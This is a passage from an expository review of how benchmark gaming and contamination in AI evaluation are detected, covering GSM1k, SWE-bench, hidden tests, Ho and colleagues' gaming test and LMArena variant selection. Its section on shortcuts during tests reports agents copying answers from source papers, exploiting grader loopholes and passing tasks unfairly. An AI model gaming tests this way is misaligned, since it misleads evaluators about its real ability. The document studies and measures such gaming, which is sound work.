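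Noise is also a problem, because the estimate combines eight scores. If each test had 198 questions, like GPQA-Diamond, and the errors were independent, the margin of error would be about 19 points. With 2,000 questions per test, it would still be about 6 points. Some of the error cancels when models answer the same questions, but a gain of 6 points could easily go undetected on a benchmark of ordinary size.

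### Ability and scores on an S-shaped curve

The assumption that the bracket is the same for both laboratories can fail even when nobody games anything. Scores can't go below 0% or above 100%, so they usually rise slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. A simple curve with this shape is

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\text{ability}-\text{difficulty})}}$$

Ho and colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to their data, with a separate slope for each benchmark. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. In the table, three honest laboratories each improve by one unit of ability.

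| Ability | Test of difficulty 0 | Test of difficulty 3 | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 → 1 | 50% → 73% | 5% → 12% | +16 points |
| 1 → 2 | 73% → 88% | 12% → 27% | 0 |
| 2 → 3 | 88% → 95% | 27% → 50% | −16 points |

For the weakest laboratory, the gap between the easy test and the hard one widens by 16 points, which looks like gaming if the easy test is the public one. Subtracting the middle laboratory's change in the gap still leaves 16 points, and subtracting the strongest laboratory's change doubles the figure to 32, so the comparison would make whichever laboratory was behind look as if it were gaming.

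This is a practical concern when comparing advertised and unadvertised tests, because the unadvertised ones tend to be newer and harder. Ho and colleagues therefore left benchmarks from before 2024 out of their comparison. The simplest remedy is to choose tests of equal difficulty, since two tests with the same curve will respond equally to any improvement.

Another remedy is to convert each score into log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers. If the scores follow the curve exactly, log-odds equal ability minus difficulty. The log-odds on both tests then rise by one unit in every row of the table, so the false signal disappears.

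Real tests deviate from the curve, however. On a multiple-choice test with four options, guessing alone gives a score of about 25%. If the test of difficulty 3 had this format, the weakest laboratory's score would go from about 29% to 34%, and the log-odds would rise by only 0.25 instead of 1. An investigator can correct for guessing, but must also estimate the slope correctly and allow for errors in the answer key.

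Dekoninck and colleagues plot the scores of 20 other models on the original benchmark against their scores on the second test. They avoid choosing a formula by fitting a smooth curve through these points, which gives the expected score on the original benchmark for any score on the second test. In their illustration, a model scores 60% on the second test, so its expected score on the original is 37%. It actually scores 72%, so the estimated contamination effect is 35 points. When they deliberately trained models on benchmark questions or rewordings of them, this method, with newly generated questions as the second test, caught 98% of the models.

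The curve accounts for differences in difficulty and can take whatever shape fits the data. It also uses many models instead of a single comparison laboratory, so one dishonest competitor matters less. But if most of the 20 models had gamed the benchmark to a similar degree, their inflated scores would look normal against the curve.

### A simulated market for AI models

Nobody can check these estimates in real markets, because a model's true ability is unknown. In a simulation, the researchers set it themselves. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market with six fictional developers, an evaluator that publishes scores, a news outlet, a regulator, four kinds of funder and 51 groups of consumers. Each run covers 40 months.

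Every simulated model has six abilities: reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and carrying out tasks with tools. A benchmark score is a weighted average of these, plus noise. Consumers' satisfaction is a weighted average of the same abilities, but with their own weights. In some runs, language models play the developers, funders and regulator, and in others those actors follow fixed rules.

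The researchers set the benchmarks' weights to differ from consumers' weights. Reasoning has an average weight of about 26% across the 13 benchmarks, compared with 18% among consumers. Communication averages about 17% in the benchmarks, while consumers start by giving it 27%. Developers infer from their scores what each benchmark rewards. When they divide their research effort among the abilities, they base 80% of the decision on that inference and 20% on what consumers want. Scores can therefore rise faster than consumer satisfaction, even though no developer sees a test question or breaks a rule.

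Money strengthens the effect of high scores in the simulation by Dave and colleagues. Consumers choose developers partly by their scores, and developers spend the resulting revenue on research that raises their abilities. Outside funders add to the same budget. Funders played by language models see the scores, while rule-based funders respond instead to market share or its growth, safety incidents and, in some cases, press coverage. Removing the funders had no stable effect on market concentration, so the simulation offers little evidence about what funding does.

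Their main experiment replaced public benchmarks with private ones. In the runs with language models, the gap between scores and consumers' satisfaction shrank on 10 of the 13 benchmarks but widened on the ones for instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning.

This is because the private tests weight the six abilities differently from the public ones. The clinical benchmark mostly measures knowledge, but its private version gives more weight to reasoning, in which the developers are stronger. If a model has 0.7 in reasoning and 0.5 in knowledge, moving a tenth of the total weight from knowledge to reasoning raises its score by two points without changing the model or its usefulness to a doctor. When Dave and colleagues kept the weights identical and changed only how the scores were reported, each benchmark's gap widened in 40% to 70% of runs, roughly what chance would produce.

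In the rule-based runs, at least 93% of the change came from scoring the same abilities differently. The developers hardly changed what they worked on. So the result mostly shows the effect of a private test measuring a slightly different mix of abilities, rather than how developers respond to secrecy. As with the bracket in the simple model, a second test can create or hide a gap if its scores don't vary with ability in the same way as the first test's.

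The simulation can't show that real benchmarks have drifted away from what customers need, because Dave and colleagues assigned the benchmark weights, the consumers' needs and the private weights themselves. Other choices change the results. For example, if only consumers with a strong interest in safety count, 4 of the 13 benchmarks switch between shrinking and widening. The difference between public and private weights also combines memorised questions, training for the task and deliberately different private questions, so the results can't show which of them matters. The researchers present their findings as hypotheses to test on real data.

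In a smaller experiment that came closer to gaming in the usual sense, developers could pay the evaluator for early information about new benchmarks and for extra attempts at each benchmark, of which only the best counted. The average gap between score and satisfaction widened by about one point in both runs that used language models, but two runs are at most evidence of the effect's direction.

The simulation might be more useful for testing detection methods. A researcher could add a known benchmark-specific gain to one developer's scores and give a colleague only the published results. The colleague would then try to identify that developer by comparing scores across tests and laboratories. Repeating this many times, including runs in which every developer is honest, would show how often the method detects a 6-point gain and how often it wrongly flags a developer that is merely behind.

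## Testing models on newly written and hidden questions

In the simulation by Dave and colleagues, the private tests measured a different mix of abilities from the public ones, so a gap between their scores was weak evidence of gaming. Other researchers have tried to copy well-known benchmarks as closely as possible, using questions that developers had never seen. If the copy is close enough, ability affects both scores equally, and the gap between them in the score model above reflects only the benchmark-specific gain.

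### Two rebuilt image tests

CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are collections of pictures that a model has to sort into categories such as cars. By 2019, researchers had competed on both for almost ten years, often adjusting their models to score better on the same test pictures. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated the original procedures to collect 2,000 new pictures for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. They used the same sources and gave the people who checked the labels the original instructions, but every model did worse on the new pictures.

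| Test | Model | Old pictures | New pictures | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | An older method | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet | Best model | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |

Such a drop could come from tuning to the old pictures, from harder new pictures, or from chance. Chance can't explain it, because the margin of error with 10,000 pictures is about one point. To tell whether tuning or difficulty caused it, Recht and colleagues compared earlier and later models. Later models come out of more rounds of tuning, so they should have lost the most if tuning were the cause. Instead, they tended to lose less, and the ranking hardly changed. Each extra point on the old test came with 1.7 extra points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet.

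The 1.7 is less impressive than it looks, because a model at 98% has almost no room to improve on the old test. On a log-odds scale, which allows for this, the best CIFAR-10 model in the table fell by 1.1 and the older method by 0.8, so the best model lost slightly more. The stable ranking doesn't depend on the scale, though, and would be surprising if some teams had tuned much more than others.

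Another experiment showed that a difference in difficulty alone can easily produce a gap. Recht and colleagues asked several people whether each new ImageNet picture showed its intended category, then built three test sets that differed in how many people had said yes. All the pictures were correctly labelled. Average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the old test for the set that best matched the original pictures, 3.2 points lower for an easier set, and 2.1 points higher for the easiest. An investigator looking for gaming could have found a large gap or none, depending on how the pictures were selected, which hardly anyone would think to report.

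Recht and colleagues concluded that slightly harder pictures were the most likely cause. They could not rule out that tuning had raised every model's score by the same amount. To detect that, a benchmark's makers would have to split their pictures at random and keep one half secret for several years. Recht and colleagues did not know of anyone having done this for either test.

### New problems in school mathematics

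With language models, contamination is another possible cause of a gap. To look for it, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, commissioned GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems that imitate the public benchmark GSM8K. Human writers, working without language models, each saw three GSM8K problems and wrote new ones that took about as many steps to solve. Other people then solved the new problems without seeing the writers' answers, and the researchers discarded any problem on which the two answers differed. They then dropped problems until the remaining answers were about as large as those in GSM8K.

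The new problems seem to match GSM8K well. People shown four GSM8K problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems or 4.4 new ones, so the new ones may be slightly easier. Two models that predate GSM8K's publication did about equally well on both tests. However, such early models are weak at mathematics, and similar scores are little evidence of equal difficulty when a model fails most problems on both tests.

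Models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems. Nearly all models in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on them, while scores for the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic hardly dropped. For a single model that scores around 70%, the margin of error on the gap is about 3.6 points, so a pattern across a whole family is much better evidence than one model's result. Even the models with large gaps had learned some mathematics. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower but still solved more than half of the new problems.

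The small gaps among leading models don't show that their developers kept GSM8K out of the training data. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and Zhang and colleagues think it unlikely that the company had cleaned the data for that model alone. They suspect that a strong enough model learns to solve such problems whether or not it has seen the test. A leak also can't raise a high score by much, since a model that would solve 95% of the problems anyway can gain at most five points.

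Zhang and colleagues also measured the probability each model assigned to the wording of the GSM8K test problems, because models tend to assign a higher probability to text from their training data. Models that assigned the wording a higher probability tended to have larger gaps, with a rank correlation of 0.36, which suggests that some had partly memorised the test. There were clear exceptions, such as Math-Shepherd, which had one of the largest gaps but assigned the wording a rather low probability. The Llemma models assigned it a high probability, and their developers had found a few GSM8K problems in the training data, yet the models showed almost no gap. Leaked questions are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a gap. A developer can also produce one by training on very similar problems, or by saving many versions of a model and releasing the one with the best GSM8K score.

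Some little-known models near the top of a public leaderboard did much worse on the new problems. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as an example of Goodhart's law. That is plausible, since a high rank may have been the best way for such a model to attract attention. But choosing models for their high scores also selects some that were lucky, and their scores would fall on any second test.

### Old and new models with the same preparation

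GSM1k can't reveal gains from practice because its problems are of the same kind as GSM8K's. The best evidence of those gains is Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' comparison of models from before and after November 2023. Around that date, the developers of Qwen added examples of instructions and answers to their training text. The developers of StableLM 2 rewrote some of their training text to look more like questions and answers, and those of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their mix of data partly by its effect on benchmark scores. Moving the cutoff date by a few months did not change the findings.

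The newer models' lead comes from the equation

$$A = \alpha\,\max(0,\ \log C - c) + \theta N + r + \varepsilon$$

where $A$ is a model's score, $C$ is the computing power used to train it, $c$ is the point at which models begin to do better than guessing, $r$ is the score from guessing and $\varepsilon$ is noise. $N$ is 1 for the newer models and 0 for the older ones, so $\theta$ is the newer models' average lead at equal computing power: the 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. Models from one family share much of their training, so the researchers treated each family as a group when they calculated the margin of error.

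This is only a before-and-after comparison, and any other improvement in training around that date would also raise $\theta$. The identical practice helps address this problem. It helped the older models far more than the newer ones, often raising their scores ten points or more from the level of guessing, and brought $\theta$ close to zero on both tests.

Newer models lost their lead on MMLU after all the models were trained on questions from other multiple-choice tests. If the lead had come from leaked answers, it should have remained, because those questions could teach the older models how to handle the format but could not give them the answers to MMLU. A change of format also suggests that leaked answers were not the cause. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues ran MMLU without listing the options and compared the probabilities a model assigned to each possible answer as a continuation of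 the question. The newer models' lead disappeared, and on two other benchmarks a lead had appeared once the options were listed. The format result alone would be weaker evidence, because a model that had memorised only the letters of the correct answers would also lose its advantage when there were no letters to choose from. It is much harder to explain why such a model would lose its lead after all the models were trained on unrelated questions.

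GSM8K had no comparable change of format, but GSM1k provides some evidence. The largest drop on the new problems was 8 points, less than half of the newer models' 19-point lead. This comparison is rough because the two studies did not cover exactly the same models, but it suggests that most of the lead carried over to unseen problems, as one would expect if the lead came from practice.

Giving the models equal practice also changed their rankings. On GSM8K, models moved by an average of 7.7 places out of 56, and one moved by 21. Before the practice, Qwen 1.5 looked clearly better than Llama 2 and Pythia at the same computing power. Afterwards, the three families followed much the same trend. The image models had kept their order on new pictures, and one likely reason is that benchmarks of that era came with a training set that everybody used. Developers of language models choose their own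 training data, so their models can differ a lot in how well prepared they are for a particular test.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, recommend routinely giving models equal practice before benchmark tests, because benchmarks of similar skills otherwise rank models in contradictory ways. But someone has to choose the practice material, and Wang and Heckel point out that different sets of reasoning problems can give the same model substantially different scores. They also note that the training questions supplied with MMLU mostly test reading comprehension rather than general knowledge. These difficulties were part of the reason they let models practise on unsolved benchmark questions instead.

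### SWE-bench Verified and its successor

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bugs from twelve public software projects. A model gets a description of the bug and the project's code, and it passes if its fix satisfies tests it can't see. OpenAI published this version in 2024 after engineers had screened the tasks. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it would stop reporting scores on the benchmark, and advised other developers to do the same.

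One reason was unfair tests. Engineers examined 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved reliably in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks. In one case, the hidden tests required a function name that the description never mentioned. The faulty tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark. If an honest model fails all of them, it can't score more than about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. OpenAI chose the 138 tasks because o3 had struggled with them, so the 59.4% can't be applied to the other 362.

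The other reason was contamination. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns about each task. Each model reproduced the original repair or details of the task's wording for at least some tasks. Google's model reproduced parts of both when given only a task's identification number. This is strong evidence that the models had been trained on the material, but it doesn't show how much this raised their scores.

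The unfair tasks give a rough idea of how much contamination raises scores. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible from the description alone, which amounts to 6.2 points on a benchmark of 500 tasks. The true gain could be smaller, because some of the 31 may have been good guesses, or larger, because contamination may have helped with ordinary tasks too. In one of the 31 tasks, the model's reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced the option that the hidden tests required. A programmer who knew the software well might have remembered the same thing, which would not be considered cheating.

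OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, where its checks had found less contamination. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July 2026, when its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of these tasks were broken too.

Engineers reviewing the tasks marked 34.1% as broken. For 9.4% of all tasks, the main problem was that the tests were too lenient. Most of the other broken tasks, about a quarter of the benchmark, should have been impossible to pass honestly, limiting honest models to about 75%. A score of 80.3% therefore suggests that models passed some tasks they had no fair way to solve, unless the engineers were too strict. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis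 had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' own histories, which could explain those passes.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes a repaired version of the benchmark that appeared in October. Its makers reviewed all 731 tasks, repaired 391 and discarded 89, leaving about a third unchanged. The new version should measure ability better, but its scores aren't directly comparable with earlier ones, so anyone who wants to follow scores over time will have to run the old models again.

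### Coding tests with a date on every task

Benchmark makers can also keep adding tasks newer than the models' training data and record when each one appeared. In *Task Contamination*, Li and Flanigan (2023) had compared whole datasets by date and found that models did better on those released before their training data was collected than on later ones, even after allowing for difficulty.

LiveCodeBench, which the review *Vibe Coding* (2026) describes as a standard comparison, tests models on new problems from programming contests. *SWE-rebench* (2025) does the same with software repair tasks. Its operators run every model themselves, with the same scaffold and prompts, and repeat the whole test five times. They also mark results as possibly contaminated if any task is older than the model's release. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) reports that leading agents (models that carry out tasks with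 tools) did poorly on newly reported faults. This could mean that older scores were inflated or that the new tasks were harder.

Dates can separate these explanations if two models' training data end at different times. In this invented example, model A's data end in March and model B's in September.

| Tasks published | Model A | Model B | B's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–February | 60% | 65% | 5 points |
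| April–August | 50% | 59% | 9 points |
| October–November | 52% | 57% | 5 points |

Only model B could have seen the tasks from April to August, and its lead is four points larger on them. If those tasks were harder, they were harder for both models. This comparison is a difference-in-differences estimate with a known date of exposure, which fixed benchmarks rarely offer. But with 200 tasks per period, the margin of error could be as large as 12 points, so detecting a four-point effect would take many more tasks or many pairs of models.

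Constant renewal also makes quality control harder. For *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, 23 engineers spent 404 hours settling doubtful cases. A benchmark that collects new tasks automatically can hardly repeat this review for every batch, and the tasks would no longer be fresh by the time the engineers finished. Some of its tasks will probably have the same faults that OpenAI found.

### Shortcuts during the test

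A model cannot remember the answer to a new question, but an agent with access to files or the web may still be able to look it up. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) audited the records of 2,385 agent runs on 15 benchmarks. For each run, the researchers asked whether the test made a shortcut available, whether the agent used it, and whether the grader gave credit for the result. A language model made the first judgement, and the researchers checked its citations against the records. In a sample of 53 hand-labelled runs, this method found 29 of the 38 cases in which an agent had copied from a source, and it wrongly flagged 2 of the 12 honest runs.

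The problem was concentrated in a few benchmarks. On Frontier Science, where agents are supposed to solve research problems themselves, 67% of the audited runs were misleading, mostly because the agent had found the original paper and copied from it. The audit covered only the 494 successful runs out of 960, so the misleading share of all attempts was closer to a third. The share was 21.7% among the audited runs on SWE-bench Verified, but Shao and colleagues had picked those runs because they looked suspicious. They found no misleading runs on five of the benchmarks.

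For five cases, there was also a score without the shortcut. The table shows the difference on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Benchmark | Shortcut | Score inflation |
|---|---|---|
| WildClawBench | The grader gave full marks to an empty submission | 1.00 |
| EdgeBench | A loophole in the scoring program | 0.859 |
| EdgeBench | Feedback that revealed the target | 0.835 |
| A test of causal reasoning | The order of the variables gave away the answer | 0.621 |
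| Frontier Science | The original paper was available | 0.447 |

These differences are much larger than the 8 points on GSM1k, but they come from cases where a shortcut was known to have worked, so we can't use them to estimate how inflated a typical score is. Shao and colleagues built the causal reasoning case as a demonstration. The Frontier Science figure is the difference between runs that closely matched the original paper, which averaged 0.850, and runs that didn't, which averaged 0.403. Whether a run found the paper depended on the agent's own searches, so the two groups may differ in other ways.

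Closing the shortcut and rerunning the same agent on the same task shows the cause of a difference in results much more clearly than any comparison of old and new questions. It is harder to tell who is responsible, because the developer may not have known that its agent would look for the paper, and the empty submission didn't require a strategy from anyone.

### Do hidden tests help?

A hidden test should protect against memorised answers for as long as it stays hidden. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, question how much this achieves. They studied 60 benchmarks and counted one as saturated when its best models had become too similar to tell apart. Their index is

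$$S = e^{-R^2}, \qquad R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\text{SE}}$$

where $s_1$ and $s_5$ are the scores of the best and the fifth-best model and SE is the standard error of the difference between them. $S$ is close to 1 if the five models are practically tied. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation. Those with private test questions did no better than the public ones.

This is weak evidence against hidden tests, because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If two of those four were saturated, the true saturation rate among private benchmarks could be anywhere from 7% to 93%.

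The index also depends on a debatable choice. To keep very large benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error as if a test had only the square root of its actual number of questions. If the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best 90% on 10,000 questions, the difference is far too large to be due to chance. But calculated as if the test had 100 questions, the index is 0.78, which counts as saturated. With the actual number, it would be practically zero. Switching to the actual number puts more than four in five of the benchmarks into a different category, although their order stays much the same.

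Saturation does not measure gaming, because models that really master a subject will reach top scores on a hidden test as well as a public one. A private benchmark may therefore saturate as quickly as a public one even if its questions never leaked.

Hidden tests have other drawbacks. To test the commercial models on GSM1k, Zhang and colleagues had to send the problems to the developers' servers and trust that the developers wouldn't train on them. In *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025), Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues object that outsiders can't check how the owner of a private test selects and scores its questions. OpenAI's engineers could find so many faulty coding tasks only because they could read the tasks.

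Wohnig and colleagues propose replacing a fixed share of the questions in every round and publishing the retired ones. If the organisers chose the retired questions at random, they would create the experiment Recht and colleagues wanted. Later models could answer both the published and the still-hidden questions from the same batch. The two sets would differ only by chance and by publication, so a gap larger than the margin of error would have to come from exposure to the published questions.

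### A gap that needs no gaming

The same questions can give different scores under different scoring rules. Suppose a model has a 97% chance of answering each question correctly on any try, independently of its other tries. It would score about 97% if each question got one try, but about 86% if a question counted as solved only when the model answered it correctly five times in a row.

The stricter rule alone explains the drop, though someone who saw only the two numbers might suspect gaming. The size of the drop depends on how the mistakes are spread across questions. A model that always fails the same 3% of the questions would score 97% under either rule.

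The way a test's questions are chosen can also bias comparisons between models. Wohnig and colleagues criticise Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark whose organisers kept only questions that five chosen models had failed. This selection makes those five look worse than new models of equal ability. A fresh test is a fair comparison with the original only if its makers choose questions in the same way and allow the same number of tries.

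### Cause, size and intent

A gap between two scores is better evidence of its cause when little else differs between them. Closing a shortcut and repeating the run changes only one thing, and randomly splitting one batch of questions comes close to that. More changed in GSM1k, which required new writers, and in the image tests, which required new pictures and new people to judge them. The closest citation design, the IFBSCP, has a similar weakness, because a journal's recent papers differ from its older ones in more than whether citations to them count toward the impact factor.

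The gap can also be larger or smaller than the benchmark-specific gain. It is too large if the new questions are harder, as they probably were for the image tests. It is too small if the gain carries over to new questions of the same type but not to other tests of the ability, or if the model is so strong that it hardly needed the leaked answers. The absence of a gap therefore suggests that the score is a fair measure of how well the model answers that type of question, but the developer may still have trained on the test.

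None of these experiments can establish intent. Software developers publish their fixes and AI developers train on public code, so a model can learn the answers to SWE-bench Verified without anyone planning it. Deliberately including the benchmark in the training data could produce the same gap. Internal records might show which happened in a particular case. Without them, researchers have to look at which benchmarks show gaps. Accidental contamination should affect any benchmark that is widely copied on the web, whether or not the developer advertises its score, while deliberate preparation should be concentrated on benchmarks where a high score benefits the developer.

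## Comparing scores across laboratories and benchmarks

Ho and colleagues came close to testing whether benchmark gains are concentrated where a high score benefits the developer. Their paper is mainly about the speed of AI progress, but its appendix "Detecting Benchmark Gaming" compares benchmarks on which leading laboratories have reported scores with benchmarks on which none of them has. If laboratories prepare for the benchmarks they report, or publish only flattering results, their models should look more capable on the first group.

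### One scale for 38 benchmarks

The comparison needs a common scale, because the benchmarks differ in difficulty and most pairs of models have scores on few of the same benchmarks. The study's 1,324 scores cover only about a fifth of the 6,802 possible combinations of model and benchmark. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared through a third model that shares a benchmark with each. If model A beats model B on one benchmark and B beats model C on another, A is probably more capable than C.

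Ho and colleagues fitted their S-shaped curve by adjusting each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope until the predicted scores were as close as possible to the real ones. Only the difference between capability and difficulty matters, so adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged. To fix the scale, the researchers set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65, and the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year.

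### Reported and unreported benchmarks

For the gaming test, a benchmark counts as "optimized-for" if OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba or Mistral has publicly reported a score on it. Nine benchmarks from 2024 or later meet this definition. Ho and colleagues compared them with the ten unreported benchmarks from the same period that had results for the most models, and estimated each model's capability separately from the two groups.

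Separate estimates have separate scales, so the researchers included one benchmark at a time in both groups as a fixed point. Averaged over all choices of fixed point, the models' estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks. That difference equals about two and a half months of progress, and would raise a score from 50% to 53% on a test with WinoGrande's slope.

The researchers used a permutation test, like the one for Italy, to see how easily chance could produce such a gap. They divided the benchmarks at random into two equal groups, ignoring which ones laboratories had reported, and measured the gap again. They did this 100 times for each fixed point. The p-value ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 depending on the fixed point, with an average of 0.22. Ho and colleagues conclude that their results give no statistically significant evidence that developers optimise for benchmarks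 or report scores strategically.

### Gaming that this test could miss

With only 19 benchmarks, the test could have detected only a fairly large gap. If random splits produce gaps that follow a bell curve, an average p-value of 0.22 means that the observed gap would have had to be about 0.19 to 0.26 units to reach significance, depending on whether the test counts gaps in one direction or both. That is four to six months of progress. The data are therefore compatible with no gaming, but also with an advantage that would matter a good deal when several laboratories are only months apart.

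The method also can't distinguish a gamed benchmark from an easy one, even with more data. If gaming raised every model's performance on a benchmark of difficulty 2 by half a unit, the scores would match those on a benchmark of difficulty 1.5 that nobody had gamed, and the method would estimate the difficulty as 1.5. The benchmark used as the fixed point doesn't prevent this, because only its own difficulty is fixed. The method can therefore detect only gains that some models have and others lack, and a comparison of two laboratories that have both gamed the same benchmark has the same limitation.

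The definition of a reported benchmark also dilutes gains of that kind. A single report from one laboratory puts a benchmark in the "optimized-for" group for every laboratory's models. If one of the eight laboratories gained 0.4 units on the tests it advertised and the other seven gained nothing, the average gain would be only 0.05 units. The definition has no dates, so a benchmark first reported in 2025 counts as "optimized-for" even for models from 2024.

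Laboratories may also prepare for tests they never report. An independent leaderboard might publish the results anyway, or a laboratory might drop a test from its announcement because the preparation didn't work well enough. In both cases, the preparation would raise scores on unreported tests and shrink the gap between them and the reported ones.

The choice of data also makes gaming harder to find. Leaving out benchmarks from before 2024 keeps the two groups similar in difficulty, but it removes GSM8K and MMLU, the two tests where Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that preparation explained newer models' lead. Ho and colleagues also avoided models that developers had heavily optimised for one benchmark, such as the many agents built for SWE-bench Verified. This is sensible for measuring general progress, but it excludes some of the models most likely to show gaming.

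Even a significant gap would have been ambiguous, because the two groups of benchmarks test different skills. Three of the nine reported benchmarks test programming and two test mathematics. The unreported ones from the same years cover skills such as playing computer games, creative writing and recognising where a photograph was taken. Customers pay for programming, so laboratories have a good reason to improve their models' programming even if nobody publishes a score.

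The same data would allow a sharper test. One could record when each laboratory first advertised a score on each benchmark, then check whether its later models did better on that benchmark than their general capability predicts, compared with models from laboratories that had not advertised it. Because this is a difference-in-differences estimate, neither a benchmark's difficulty nor a laboratory's constant strengths would affect it. But laboratories probably start to advertise a benchmark when they happen to do well on it, so the test would have to exclude the first advertised model. Otherwise, its lucky score would distort the comparison, much as the results of the first ASN round may have done with the Italian professors.

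### A strength in one subject

The strength of Anthropic's Claude models on SWE-bench Verified, which looked like ordinary specialisation, is part of a broader pattern. Ho and colleagues mention an analysis of much the same data in which two factors explained most of the variation in scores. The first was general capability, and the second combined strong programming with weak vision and mathematics, so the analyst called it "Claudiness".

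Epoch AI has continued the scale, with different units, as the Epoch Capabilities Index, and also calculates versions for single subjects. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. On the overall index, Astra led by 166 to 164.

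One way to tell specialisation from gaming is to check whether the pattern holds on tests too new for anyone to have prepared for. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models on a 206-task benchmark they had released the same month, covering fields such as chip design, law, finance and software engineering. GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, came first overall but did badly at software engineering. Its relative weakness there does not seem to come from one set of familiar benchmarks. This fits specialisation better than gaming, although a laboratory can also train for a whole type of task.

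### Choosing the best of several variants

The comparisons so far assume that laboratories publish the result for every model they test, but on one influential leaderboard, some laboratories could test many models in secret and publish only the best result.

The leaderboard is Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena. A visitor types in a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. A statistical model converts the votes into scores, so that the chance of model $i$ beating model $j$ is

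$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+10^{-(s_i-s_j)/400}}$$

where $s_i$ and $s_j$ are the two scores. A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the votes, and a lead of 10 points means winning just over 51%. There is no answer key to leak, and visitors keep asking new questions, so the Arena seemed harder to game than a fixed benchmark.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) examined records of about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. It found that Meta had tested 27 unnamed variants in the month before it released its Llama 4 models, or 43 including those on the Arena's separate leaderboard for images. Google had tested ten between January and March 2025. The study found no private tests by academic laboratories. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which also has models on the leaderboard. They began the study after noticing that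 the Arena showed one of these models to visitors less often than its competitors.

Choosing the best-scoring variant tends to raise the published score even if all the variants are equally good. Suppose each variant's score is equally likely to be 10 points too high or 10 points too low. If a developer tests one variant and publishes the result, the average error is zero. If it tests two and publishes the better score, that score will be 10 points too high three times out of four and 10 points too low otherwise, which makes it 5 points too high on average. With five variants, the average error is more than 9 points.

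Real errors are distributed more like a bell curve, and they shrink as votes accumulate. The table shows the expected score of the best variant when every variant's true score is 1,200 and its opponents are about equally strong.

| Variants tested | Best score, 1,000 votes each | Best score, 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| 2 | 1,206 | 1,204 |
| 10 | 1,217 | 1,210 |
| 27 | 1,222 | 1,213 |
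| 50 | 1,225 | 1,214 |

Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a small Cohere model to the real leaderboard. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models ranked between them.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* correctly objects that the scores of the identical copies were within each other's margins of error, so the experiment did not reveal a fault in the scoring. But a developer that publishes the better of two scores benefits from this kind of random difference.

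LMArena's operators have a better case against the study's simulation. The study's summary says that testing 10 variants adds about 100 points to the best score, while the detailed account says that testing 20 adds about 50. These figures can't both describe the same simulation. LMArena points out that the gain depends on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers chose. Gains of 100 and 50 points would require the variants' scores to have standard deviations of about 65 and 27 points, respectively. The operators estimate a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 points in the table.

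They add that even this gain fades once a model is public, because the new votes played no part in the selection. How fast it fades depends on whether the score still includes the old votes. If it includes 3,000 votes from before the release, a 13-point gain from luck would shrink only to about 8 points after 2,000 new votes. Discarding the old votes would remove the error immediately.

### When the variants really differ

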